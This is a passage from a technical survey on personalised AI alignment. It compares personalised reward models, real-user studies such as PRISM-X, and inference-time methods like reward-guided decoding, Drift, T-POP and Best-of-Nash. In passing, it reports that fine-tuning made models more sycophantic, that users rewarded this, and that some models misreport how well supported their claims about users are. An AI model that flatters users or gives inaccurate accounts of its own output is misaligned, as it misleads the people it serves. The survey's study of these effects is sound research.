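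Shirali and colleagues construct a DPO-style loss that finds the best shared policy if every type of user labels every comparison and there is enough data, but it uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. The odds that all types pick A rather than all picking B are the product of each type's odds, so the logarithm of the combined odds is the sum of the types' score gaps. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In a test with three simulated types, the loss raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%.

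To avoid wasting the other comparisons, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabelling the data. Personalised reward models can therefore be useful even if every user ends up with the same policy.

### Ranking accuracy and the text users get

Researchers usually judge a personalised reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the user's chosen response the higher score. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether this accuracy leads to better text. They left the policy's weights alone and used reward-guided decoding, which adds the personalised score to the policy's own score for each candidate next token. They fitted the shared parameters on one set of users, then adapted to others using part of each new user's choices:

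| Dataset | Training users (choices each) | New users (choices each) | Reward model | Largest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) | 135 million parameters | 1.7 billion |
| PRISM (conversations) | 1,232 (22) | 139 (14.5) | 0.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP (titles of academic papers) | 485 (49) | 126 (49) | 0.5 billion | 7 billion |

The methods included LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL, P-RLHF's version of DPO, and a small separate network for each user. The baselines included global reward models trained on everyone's choices without user identifiers, and prompts containing examples of the user's past choices.

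#### Reddit summaries

Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy as how often the combined score used in decoding favours the response the user chose. The table gives TLDR results for the largest policy:

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
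| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| No reward model | | 64.6% |

PAL had the highest ranking accuracy, 87.0%, but Rezk and colleagues could not use it to guide decoding in their set-up. They compared the two columns using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. (This is not the τ that stands for persistent disagreement.) Kendall's τ was 0.31 for the smallest policy and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two, so a developer would have learned little from a method's ranking accuracy about how well it guides a policy.

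LoRe worked well on this dataset, scoring 16 points above the unguided policy. The annotators differed mainly in simple matters of style, and two bases were enough.

#### Conversations with people from many countries

On PRISM, the global reward model ranked 77.9% of new users' comparisons correctly, and the best personalised model, PReF, ranked 74.3%. Those figures use one comparison from each of 139 new users, so each has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the gap could easily be chance. On all the new users' test comparisons, the gap was half as large, with the global model at 64.5% and PReF at 62.7%. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. VPL guided policies about as well as the global reward model, although its ranking accuracy was almost ten points lower.

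This was a hard test for the basis methods. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so PReF had no overlapping judgements to start from. LoRe normally builds on a strong existing reward model for datasets like this, but Rezk and colleagues left that model out. They also note that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce the published results because of a known fault in how it prepares the PRISM data.

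#### Writing titles

Pref-LaMP allows a more direct test, because it contains titles that researchers wrote for their own abstracts. The table shows ROUGE-1, the measure of word overlap used earlier for generated adapters, for policies of three sizes:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Global reward model | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
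| LoRe | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

Putting eight of the author's most relevant past examples in the prompt beat the best reward method by about 3 points with the largest policy, but did slightly worse than no personalisation with the smallest.

LoRe and the global model scored almost the same here despite ranking accuracies of 66% and 85%. Such similar scores suggest the guidance hardly changed the titles. Yet when Rezk and colleagues used the global reward model to compare titles it had guided with unguided ones, it scored the guided title higher 99.9% of the time. Studies that use the same reward model to guide and grade a policy can therefore report large gains that readers of the output would never notice.

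The result supports trying retrieved examples first, but it doesn't show that prompting is always better. The reward model stayed at half a billion parameters while the policy grew to seven billion, which favoured prompting. Choosing academic titles is also a narrow test of personal preference. The rejected titles came from other papers on similar subjects, so a global reward model could do well by checking which title fitted the abstract. Advice about a family decision, unlike a paper's title, has no single correct text to compare with.

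### When personalisation has something to gain

If people agree, there is little to learn about each of them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured this with 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposed tastes, and TLDR here means its five busiest human annotators. PersonalLLM, which Zollo and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats eight existing reward models as users and can create more by mixing them. The table gives average ranking accuracy with the most training data:

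| Dataset | Comparisons with any disagreement | One pooled model | Separate model per user | Shared model with user embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TLDR | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Personalisation raised scores by 37 points where users always disagreed and by 4 points for the human annotators. Variational preference learning (VPL) matched the pooled model, which is trained on all users' preferences together, on PersonalLLM and TLDR, but reached 62% on P-SOUPS.

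PersonalLLM's simulated users are easier to model than real people. They never contradict themselves, and because each is a mixture of known reward models, a basis method can in principle represent them exactly. Many methods still rely on simulated users for testing. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, used PersonalLLM and two other constructed datasets.

Average accuracy can also hide poor predictions for the user who most needs personalisation. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of that user's choices, the shared model with embeddings 57%, and a separate model for that user 71%. Compared with separate models, sharing parameters raised accuracy for six of the other seven users but pulled the predictions for this user towards the majority's choices.

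For unseen users, Dong and colleagues got the best results from group preference optimisation. This method adds a small network and trains it on many tasks, each of which is to predict the rest of a person's choices from a few of them. With 30 choices from a new PersonalLLM user, it reached 83%, compared with 74% for the pooled model and 85% for a reward model trained on that user's full data. Fine-tuning the pooled model on 300 of the new user's choices gave only 72%. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also trains a reward model to adapt quickly.

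Retrieved examples did very badly in this study, scoring about 50%. This seems to contradict the title-writing result, but the tasks were different. Dong and colleagues gave Llama 2, an old model, three examples and asked it to predict a choice, while Rezk and colleagues gave a newer model eight examples and asked it to write. A developer should test prompting with the model they plan to deploy.

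#### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model that was already good at recognising safe responses and sound reasoning, then tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Each cell gives accuracy on safety and then on reasoning:

| Reward model | PersonalLLM | P-SOUPS | TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92%, 84% | 92%, 84% | 92%, 84% |
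| Separate model per user | 88%, 83% | 82%, 77% | 93%, 84% |
| One pooled model | 83%, 75% | 70%, 58% | 87%, 83% |

They call this loss a "personalization tax" and warn of safety losses of up to 20%. But the pooled model lost more than the individual ones on all three datasets, so tailoring to individuals can't be the main cause. Fine-tuning on data that rewards style and contains contradictory labels probably causes most of the loss. These figures are for reward models, and a policy trained with those models could lose more or less.

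### Tests with real users

Most of these studies used simulated users or old recorded choices. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. The fine-tuned versions all started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One used P-RLHF with an embedding for each participant, and another used ordinary DPO on everyone's choices. The prompted version, which sometimes used a larger Llama model, received the person's demographic details, with or without a summary of their preferences.

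| Model | Favourite after the first response | Rating compared with the original model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with personal embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | |
| Personal details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. The personal embeddings added only about 1.5 points, and after full conversations the two fine-tuned models didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first.

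Response length explains part of the pattern. The fine-tuned models wrote longer first responses and the prompted models wrote shorter ones, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found that the personalised model kept some advantage over the original, while prompting was no longer significantly worse in people's choices and rankings. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, and participants rewarded that, as ChatGPT users did in April 2025.

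The experiment didn't test unseen users, because the personalised model had trained on the participants' earlier ratings. It also didn't test the retrieved examples that did well in title writing, since the prompts contained descriptions of people instead.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. Shown the same conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 40% of the time. Chance would be 25%, and people's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. GPT-4o's overall ranking of the four models was nearly right, but it put the pooled model above the personalised one. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences between methods in simulated tests.

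Shenfeld and colleagues ran a smaller test with 28 volunteers who really were new. Each made 15 choices, which PReF used to personalise answers from GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The researchers did not compare these answers with ones adjusted to the average volunteer, so part of the gain may have come from qualities that everyone liked.

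Written profiles also have problems. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models extract facts about users from real conversations and use the relevant ones in new answers. Human judges, who weren't the users themselves, found the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. A common error was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French.

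### A test plan

A developer can find out whether a personalised reward model is worth having as follows:

1. Ask a small group the same questions twice. If persistent disagreement is low, use one global model and stop.
2. Keep some people out of training entirely. Adapt to each of them with 5, 10 and 20 choices, and test on all their remaining choices.
3. Generate responses with the unchanged policy, a policy trained on pooled choices, the policy with the same 5 to 20 choices in its prompt, and the personalised system. Use the same base model throughout and keep lengths similar.
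4. Generate another set with each person's profile swapped for a stranger's. Any gain that survives the swap isn't personal.
5. Have the new users judge the responses without knowing the source, and ask them again once they have had time to act on the advice.
6. Collect enough judgements. Among people who chose one of the two fine-tuned models in *PRISM-X*, 52.7% chose the personalised one. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability takes about 2,600 independent judgements, and the 420 in the PReF test would reliably reveal only a split of about 57 to 43.
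7. Report results for the worst-served users, and repeat the safety and accuracy tests with the most extreme profiles.

The personalised system is worth its extra complexity only if it beats both the pooled policy and the prompt without failing the safety tests.

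## Setting preferences when the model is used

A developer who has estimated a user's preferences can act on them without training another policy. Inference-time adaptation changes a model's outputs to suit a user without changing its weights. The system can put the preferences in the prompt, adjust how the model chooses each token, or generate several responses and select one. It can also keep learning from the user's choices during use. These methods postpone decisions that RLHF would settle in advance, but training may still matter for personal preferences.

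### Instructions and stored notes

The simplest method is to tell the model what you want. An instruction such as "Answer in three sentences" takes effect immediately and works with any model, including one that outsiders can reach only by sending text. Many assistants also keep notes about each user and add them to the prompt, so that people don't have to repeat themselves. In the title-writing test, including relevant past examples in the prompt worked better than personalised reward models. The extra text takes time to process, though, and Tan and colleagues found that including a user's full history slowed the model considerably.

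A note of a user's preference is useful only if the model acts on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, checking separately whether each system could recall a preference and whether its behaviour reflected it. Many systems were good at recalling preferences but poor at acting on them, especially on health and emotional matters. The users were synthetic, and language models judged the systems.

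A model shouldn't use every stored preference in every answer. A user's love of hiking, for example, is irrelevant to a question about tax. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether models can decide when a stored preference is relevant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trains a reward model for the same decision, using people's judgements of how their own stored memories should affect a reply.

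### Scoring each token as the model writes

Reward-guided decoding changes the text while the model is writing it. *ARGS* (2024), an early version, takes the possible next tokens and gives each one the score

$$\text{score}(v)=\ell(v\mid x,y_{<t})+\omega\,r\big(x,[y_{<t},v]\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $v$ is a candidate token, and $\ell$ is the language model's score for that token, such as its probability. The reward model scores the text with the token added, and $\omega$ sets how much that reward counts. Suppose the language model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, while their rewards are 0.1 and 0.5. With $\omega=1$, the second token scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7. If $r$ is a personalised reward, two users can get different text from the same language model.

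This is slow because the reward model has to score every candidate at every step, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) points out. With 40 candidates per step, a 500-token response needs 20,000 scores. Some later methods use an approximation of the reward model that can score all the candidates at once.

Reward models also have trouble judging unfinished text. Most learn from complete responses, and the opening of an answer may not show whether the rest will be concise or correct. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that a reward model's score for the first third of a response had little correlation with its score for the whole. Developers can instead train a separate model to predict the final reward from a partial response, but this adds a training step.

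### Drift: finding the preferences behind past choices

People often can't put into words what they like about an answer. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) infers it from 50 to 100 of a user's choices without training any model. The method starts with about 40 attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To score how emotional a response is, a small language model computes the response's probability twice, once after the instruction "You are an AI assistant" and once after "You are an emotional AI assistant". The score is the second log-probability minus the first.

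For each attribute, Drift then adds up how much higher the chosen responses scored than the rejected ones. It scales these totals so that their squares sum to one, which gives the user's weights $p_i$. If the totals are 6 for "concise" and −8 for "emotional", the weights are 0.6 and −0.8. One PRISM participant who used language models only for language learning had a strong positive score for "concise" and negative scores for "old-fashioned" and "proverb".

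To write a new response, Drift keeps about seven attributes with large weights and adjusts the main model's logits:

$$h(v)=h_{\mathrm{LLM}}(v)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\big(h_i(v)-h_{\mathrm{plain}}(v)\big)$$

The terms $h_i$ and $h_{\mathrm{plain}}$ are the small model's logits with and without attribute $i$ in its instruction. A smaller β means stronger steering. If the "concise" instruction raises a token's logit by 1 in the small model, a weight of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 raise it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in the main model. This multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by about 3.3.

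With 50 choices, Drift predicted about 70% of a user's other choices, more than a reward model fitted to 500. Kim and colleagues then used 100 choices from each of several simulated users to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In 61% to 63% of comparisons, judges preferred the steered text to the original model's. Picking the best of ten samples won 53% to 54% of the time and ARGS 50% to 51%, because both relied on a reward model fitted to very little data. For real people, Kim and colleagues tested only how well Drift predicted the past choices of six PRISM participants. Their paper includes a few examples of steered text, but they didn't ask the participants what they thought of it.

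The scaling step discards the overall size of a user's totals, so 0.6 and −0.8 lead to the same weights as 6 and −8. As a result, the model is steered as strongly for someone who chose almost at random as for someone with firm tastes. A developer could avoid this by shrinking the weights when a user's choices are inconsistent.

### T-POP: learning while the user chooses

A new user has no past choices to learn from. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, collect them during use. For each request, their method works as follows:

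1. Write two responses side by side. At each step, consider the 40 likeliest next tokens for either response.
2. For the first response, pick the token with the highest reward-guided score.
3. For the second, add a bonus for tokens whose reward is still uncertain, so that the user's choice will be informative.
4. Show both responses and record which one the user prefers.
5. Refit a small reward network to all the choices so far, using the logistic loss. This runs in the background while the user carries on.

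When the user has made enough choices, the system freezes the network and writes only the first response.

Qu and colleagues tested T-POP with GPT-4o playing users who wanted answers that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting, and a separate reward model scored the results. For concise answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score rose from 0.39 without steering to 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 once learning had levelled off. Asking for concise answers in the prompt scored 0.44, while AMULET, an earlier decoding method that doesn't learn from a user's choices, scored 0.67. Across all four preferences, T-POP and AMULET tied on Llama, but T-POP did clearly better on two other models. After 20 choices, T-POP scored 0.64 with the uncertainty bonus and 0.51 when the second response was a random sample.

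Much of the gain probably comes from something other than the user's preferences. In a further test, Qu and colleagues reversed some of the choices at random to imitate careless users. With 30% reversed, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as a sign of robustness. But with half reversed, the choices contain no information about what the user wants, and the score was still 0.610. An untrained reward network scored 0.451, so more than three-quarters of the improvement remained. Even with 90% reversed, when the network should have learned to avoid concise answers, the score was 0.493, still above the untrained network's. Running the same test with real people, and swapping their learned networks with strangers', would show how much of the gain depends on the individual user.

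### Choosing among several responses

A system can also choose among finished responses without changing how the model generates them. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that an error in the reward model determines which response is selected, so quality can fall while the score keeps rising, as it does in policy training.

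The user can do the picking instead. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, work out how much this can help. The model shows $k$ responses to the same prompt, and a rival model shows one. The first model wins if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of its responses as much as the rival's. The best win rate that any method can guarantee, for every population and every rival, is

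$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If people can choose from nine suitable responses, no single alternative would be better for more than 10% of them. The limit is 20% with four responses and 50% with one.

The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players, each of whom submits one response. A player wins if the user prefers their response to all the others. If all the players draw from the same policy, they are equally likely to win, so each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. Training aims for an equilibrium, a policy that no player can gain by abandoning while the others keep it. A rival facing $k$ responses from that policy is like a player who has abandoned it, so the rival also wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. No method can guarantee a lower rate, because some users may find all the responses equally good and choose at random, and then the rival wins $1/(k+1)$ of the time whatever the model shows.

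If a thousand people each have a different favourite response, nine responses can include the favourites of only nine of them, so the guarantee doesn't mean that 90% of users get their favourite. The guarantee also depends on the rival showing a single response. If the rival draws nine from its own policy, the best guarantee falls back to 50%.

A model needs to vary its answers when users choose among several samples. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B. Nash learning produces a policy that always gives A, so 49% of users would still prefer B to any of nine samples. Cai and Zheng prove that in such cases repeated sampling from the Nash policy can't guarantee a win rate much above 50%, however many samples the user sees. A policy that gives A and B equally often would include both in 99.6% of sets of nine.

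The same arithmetic applies to the two women who ask in identical words about moving a father into a care home. If a shared policy gives each kind of advice half the time and each woman sees one response, both get the kind they want 25% of the time. If each sees four responses, both get at least one of the kind they want 88% of the time.

A developer has to train the policy for this purpose. If a policy meets the guarantee for nine responses but the user sees only one, the proven win rate drops to 10%, although actual performance may be better. Cai and Zheng haven't tested the method on language models. They also assume that somebody picks the best response correctly. Few people will read nine long answers, and a reward model that picks for them can pick the wrong one.

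### Comparing responses without a single score

Best-of-N needs one score per response, and such scores can't represent a majority cycle. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea behind Nash learning to a set of sampled responses. Its Best-of-Nash method draws N responses, uses a preference model to predict the winner of every pair, and calculates how often to give each response so that no response in the set would beat the mixture on average. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, reaches a similar answer through repeated small updates and needs less computation once the comparisons are done.

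With 64 samples per prompt, Best-of-Nash raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on Reddit summaries and from 23.9% to 48.8% on general instructions. On the summaries, it matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO, but the comparison favours Best-of-Nash because the DPO training had used other datasets. The method needs 2,016 comparisons for every answer.

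The theory makes two demands. One is an accurate preference model, with a typical error of ε in its predicted choice rates. The other is that the original policy gives every possible response a reasonable probability. Write $C$ for one divided by the probability of the rarest response. With enough samples, Hosseini and colleagues prove that

$$2\times(\text{best rival's win rate})-1\;\le\;3\,\varepsilon\,C$$

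The left side cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $3\varepsilon C$ is below 1. With an error of 5 percentage points, this requires every possible response to have a probability of at least 15%. No language model comes close to that on open-ended questions, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no inference-time method can improve on this pattern in the worst case. Because the preference model describes a whole population, the result still favours the majority unless the developer supplies a different model for each user.

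Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, drop the assumption that the developer starts with a good reward or preference model. In their setting, each response is simply good or bad, and the system has to learn which from labelled samples. They assume that the true rule belongs to a known family of rules and that the original policy gives a good response with probability at least γ. To have a good response among the samples with probability 1 − ε, it is enough to draw

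$$k\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For γ = 10% and ε = 5%, that is 30 samples.

Their system learns to compare pairs of responses, then runs a tournament and returns the response with the most wins. If it correctly judges every pair of one good and one bad response, a good response must come first, because each good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only other bad ones.

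Comparing answers can work where labelling each one separately fails. Suppose the candidate answers differ only in how cautious they are, and each prompt has its own unknown limit beyond which an answer is too risky. A model that labels answers one at a time has to guess the limit, but a model that compares two answers can safely pick the more cautious one. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a learned reward with more than two levels would also solve the problem.

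The number of training examples needed for the guarantee grows with $k^2/\varepsilon$, which is already about 27,000 at $k = 37$, the number of samples the full guarantee requires at the same γ and ε. One person couldn't label that many, and pooling labels from people who disagree would violate the assumption of a single true rule.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the user provides | Work for each answer | Access to the model |
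|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or notes | A request, or earlier conversations | One response with a longer prompt | Text only |
| Best-of-N | Nothing, if a suitable reward model exists | N responses and N scores | Text only |
| User picks from k | Time to read k responses | k responses | Text only, once a developer has trained a varied policy |
| Best-of-Nash | Nothing, if a suitable preference model exists | N responses and N(N − 1)/2 comparisons | Text only |
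| ARGS | Nothing, if a suitable reward model exists | One response, with a reward score for every candidate token | Next-token scores |
| Drift | 50 to 100 choices | One response, with eight runs of a small model per token for seven attributes | Logits, and a small model that uses the same tokens |
| T-POP | About 5 to 20 choices | Two responses while learning, then one, with reward scores for up to 80 candidates per token | Next-token probabilities |

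A system can generate several responses at the same time, so best-of-N takes little longer than a single response if enough hardware is free. But the user sees nothing until the system has finished all the responses and chosen one. T-POP took about 23 seconds for each request, with responses of up to 128 tokens, compared with 11 seconds for AMULET. At T-POP's speed, a 500-token answer would take about a minute and a half.

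Many of the strongest models give outside developers only text, so those developers can use only prompts and sampling. A company that runs its own model can use any of these methods. For most preferences about style, it makes sense to start with an instruction and try the others only if the model doesn't follow it.

### What training still decides

Inference-time adaptation reduces the number of policies a developer has to train, but it doesn't remove the dependence on training.

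Training affects whether the model follows an instruction at all. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) distinguishes between prompt examples that remind a model of something it can already do, such as translation, and those that require it to go against its usual habits, as when a user has uncommon tastes. Across three model families, ordinary post-training made models better at using the first kind and worse at using the second. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that models lose more of this flexibility under greater training pressure. The loss isn't inevitable, since a different kind of post-training proposed in *Spectrum Tuning* often made models easier to steer than either the pretrained or the usual instruction-tuned versions.

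Training also determines which responses are likely enough to appear. In the 80/20 example, a policy trained with β = 1 gives the minority's response B 20% of the time, so 14 samples are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. With β = 0.1, B appears about once in a million responses, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about three million samples. Token-level methods have a similar problem. T-POP chooses only from the 40 most likely tokens, and with β = 0.1, Drift would have to shift the log-odds by almost 14 to make B as likely as A. Hosseini and colleagues accept that when good responses have negligible probability, a developer still has to fine-tune the model.

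The reward and preference models that guide selection are also trained. If their judges overlooked broken links or had different values from the user, sampling more responses won't correct that.

Finally, training determines the default behaviour users get when they state no preference. It also partly determines whether the model asks for preferences it lacks. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes PersonalAgent, an assistant that updates a written profile of the user after each turn. Before answering, it checks whether the profile covers the preferences that matter for the request, and asks the user if it doesn't. On conversations where the profile lacked the necessary information, the original 4-billion-parameter model scored 34.7%. The best prompting method reached 48.2% and ReAct,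 a general-purpose agent method, reached 54.2%, while training raised the score to 68.4%. The training and test conversations came from the same dataset, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

### Wrong, outdated and missing information

A system that stores information about users can store mistakes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models a few facts about a person and checked what the models wrote for that person. Nearly half of the models' claims about users had no basis in what the users had said. The five models that accumulated inferences fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their earlier ones, so their mistakes last. Models' own reports of how well supported their claims are make a poor check, because the models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them. A developer can limit the damage by storing what the user said separately from what the model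 inferred, and letting the user see and correct both.

Even a correct note can go out of date. Suppose a user often asked about steak restaurants, then mentioned in a conversation about her health that she had stopped eating meat. When she asks where to have dinner, a search for similar text finds the restaurant notes but misses the one about her diet. *TransMem* (2026) addresses this by storing each change of preference as a separate record that the system can retrieve along with ordinary facts. *STALE* (2026) provides 400 synthetic test cases in which old information should no longer affect the answer. It recommends that systems explicitly determine whether each note still holds and archive those that don't. Updating notes too readily is also risky, since a user who orders one vegetarian meal may not have changed her diet.

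Wishes that a user has never expressed are the hardest to serve. The woman with the ill father may not say how much weight she gives to family duty, and her notes may contain only old questions about care-home prices, which don't show what she values. Sampling several answers lets her recognise the advice she wants, provided the policy still produces it. Otherwise the model can set out the main positions or ask her. She can answer a question in a few seconds, so it is worth asking when her reply would change the advice and a wrong guess could do harm.
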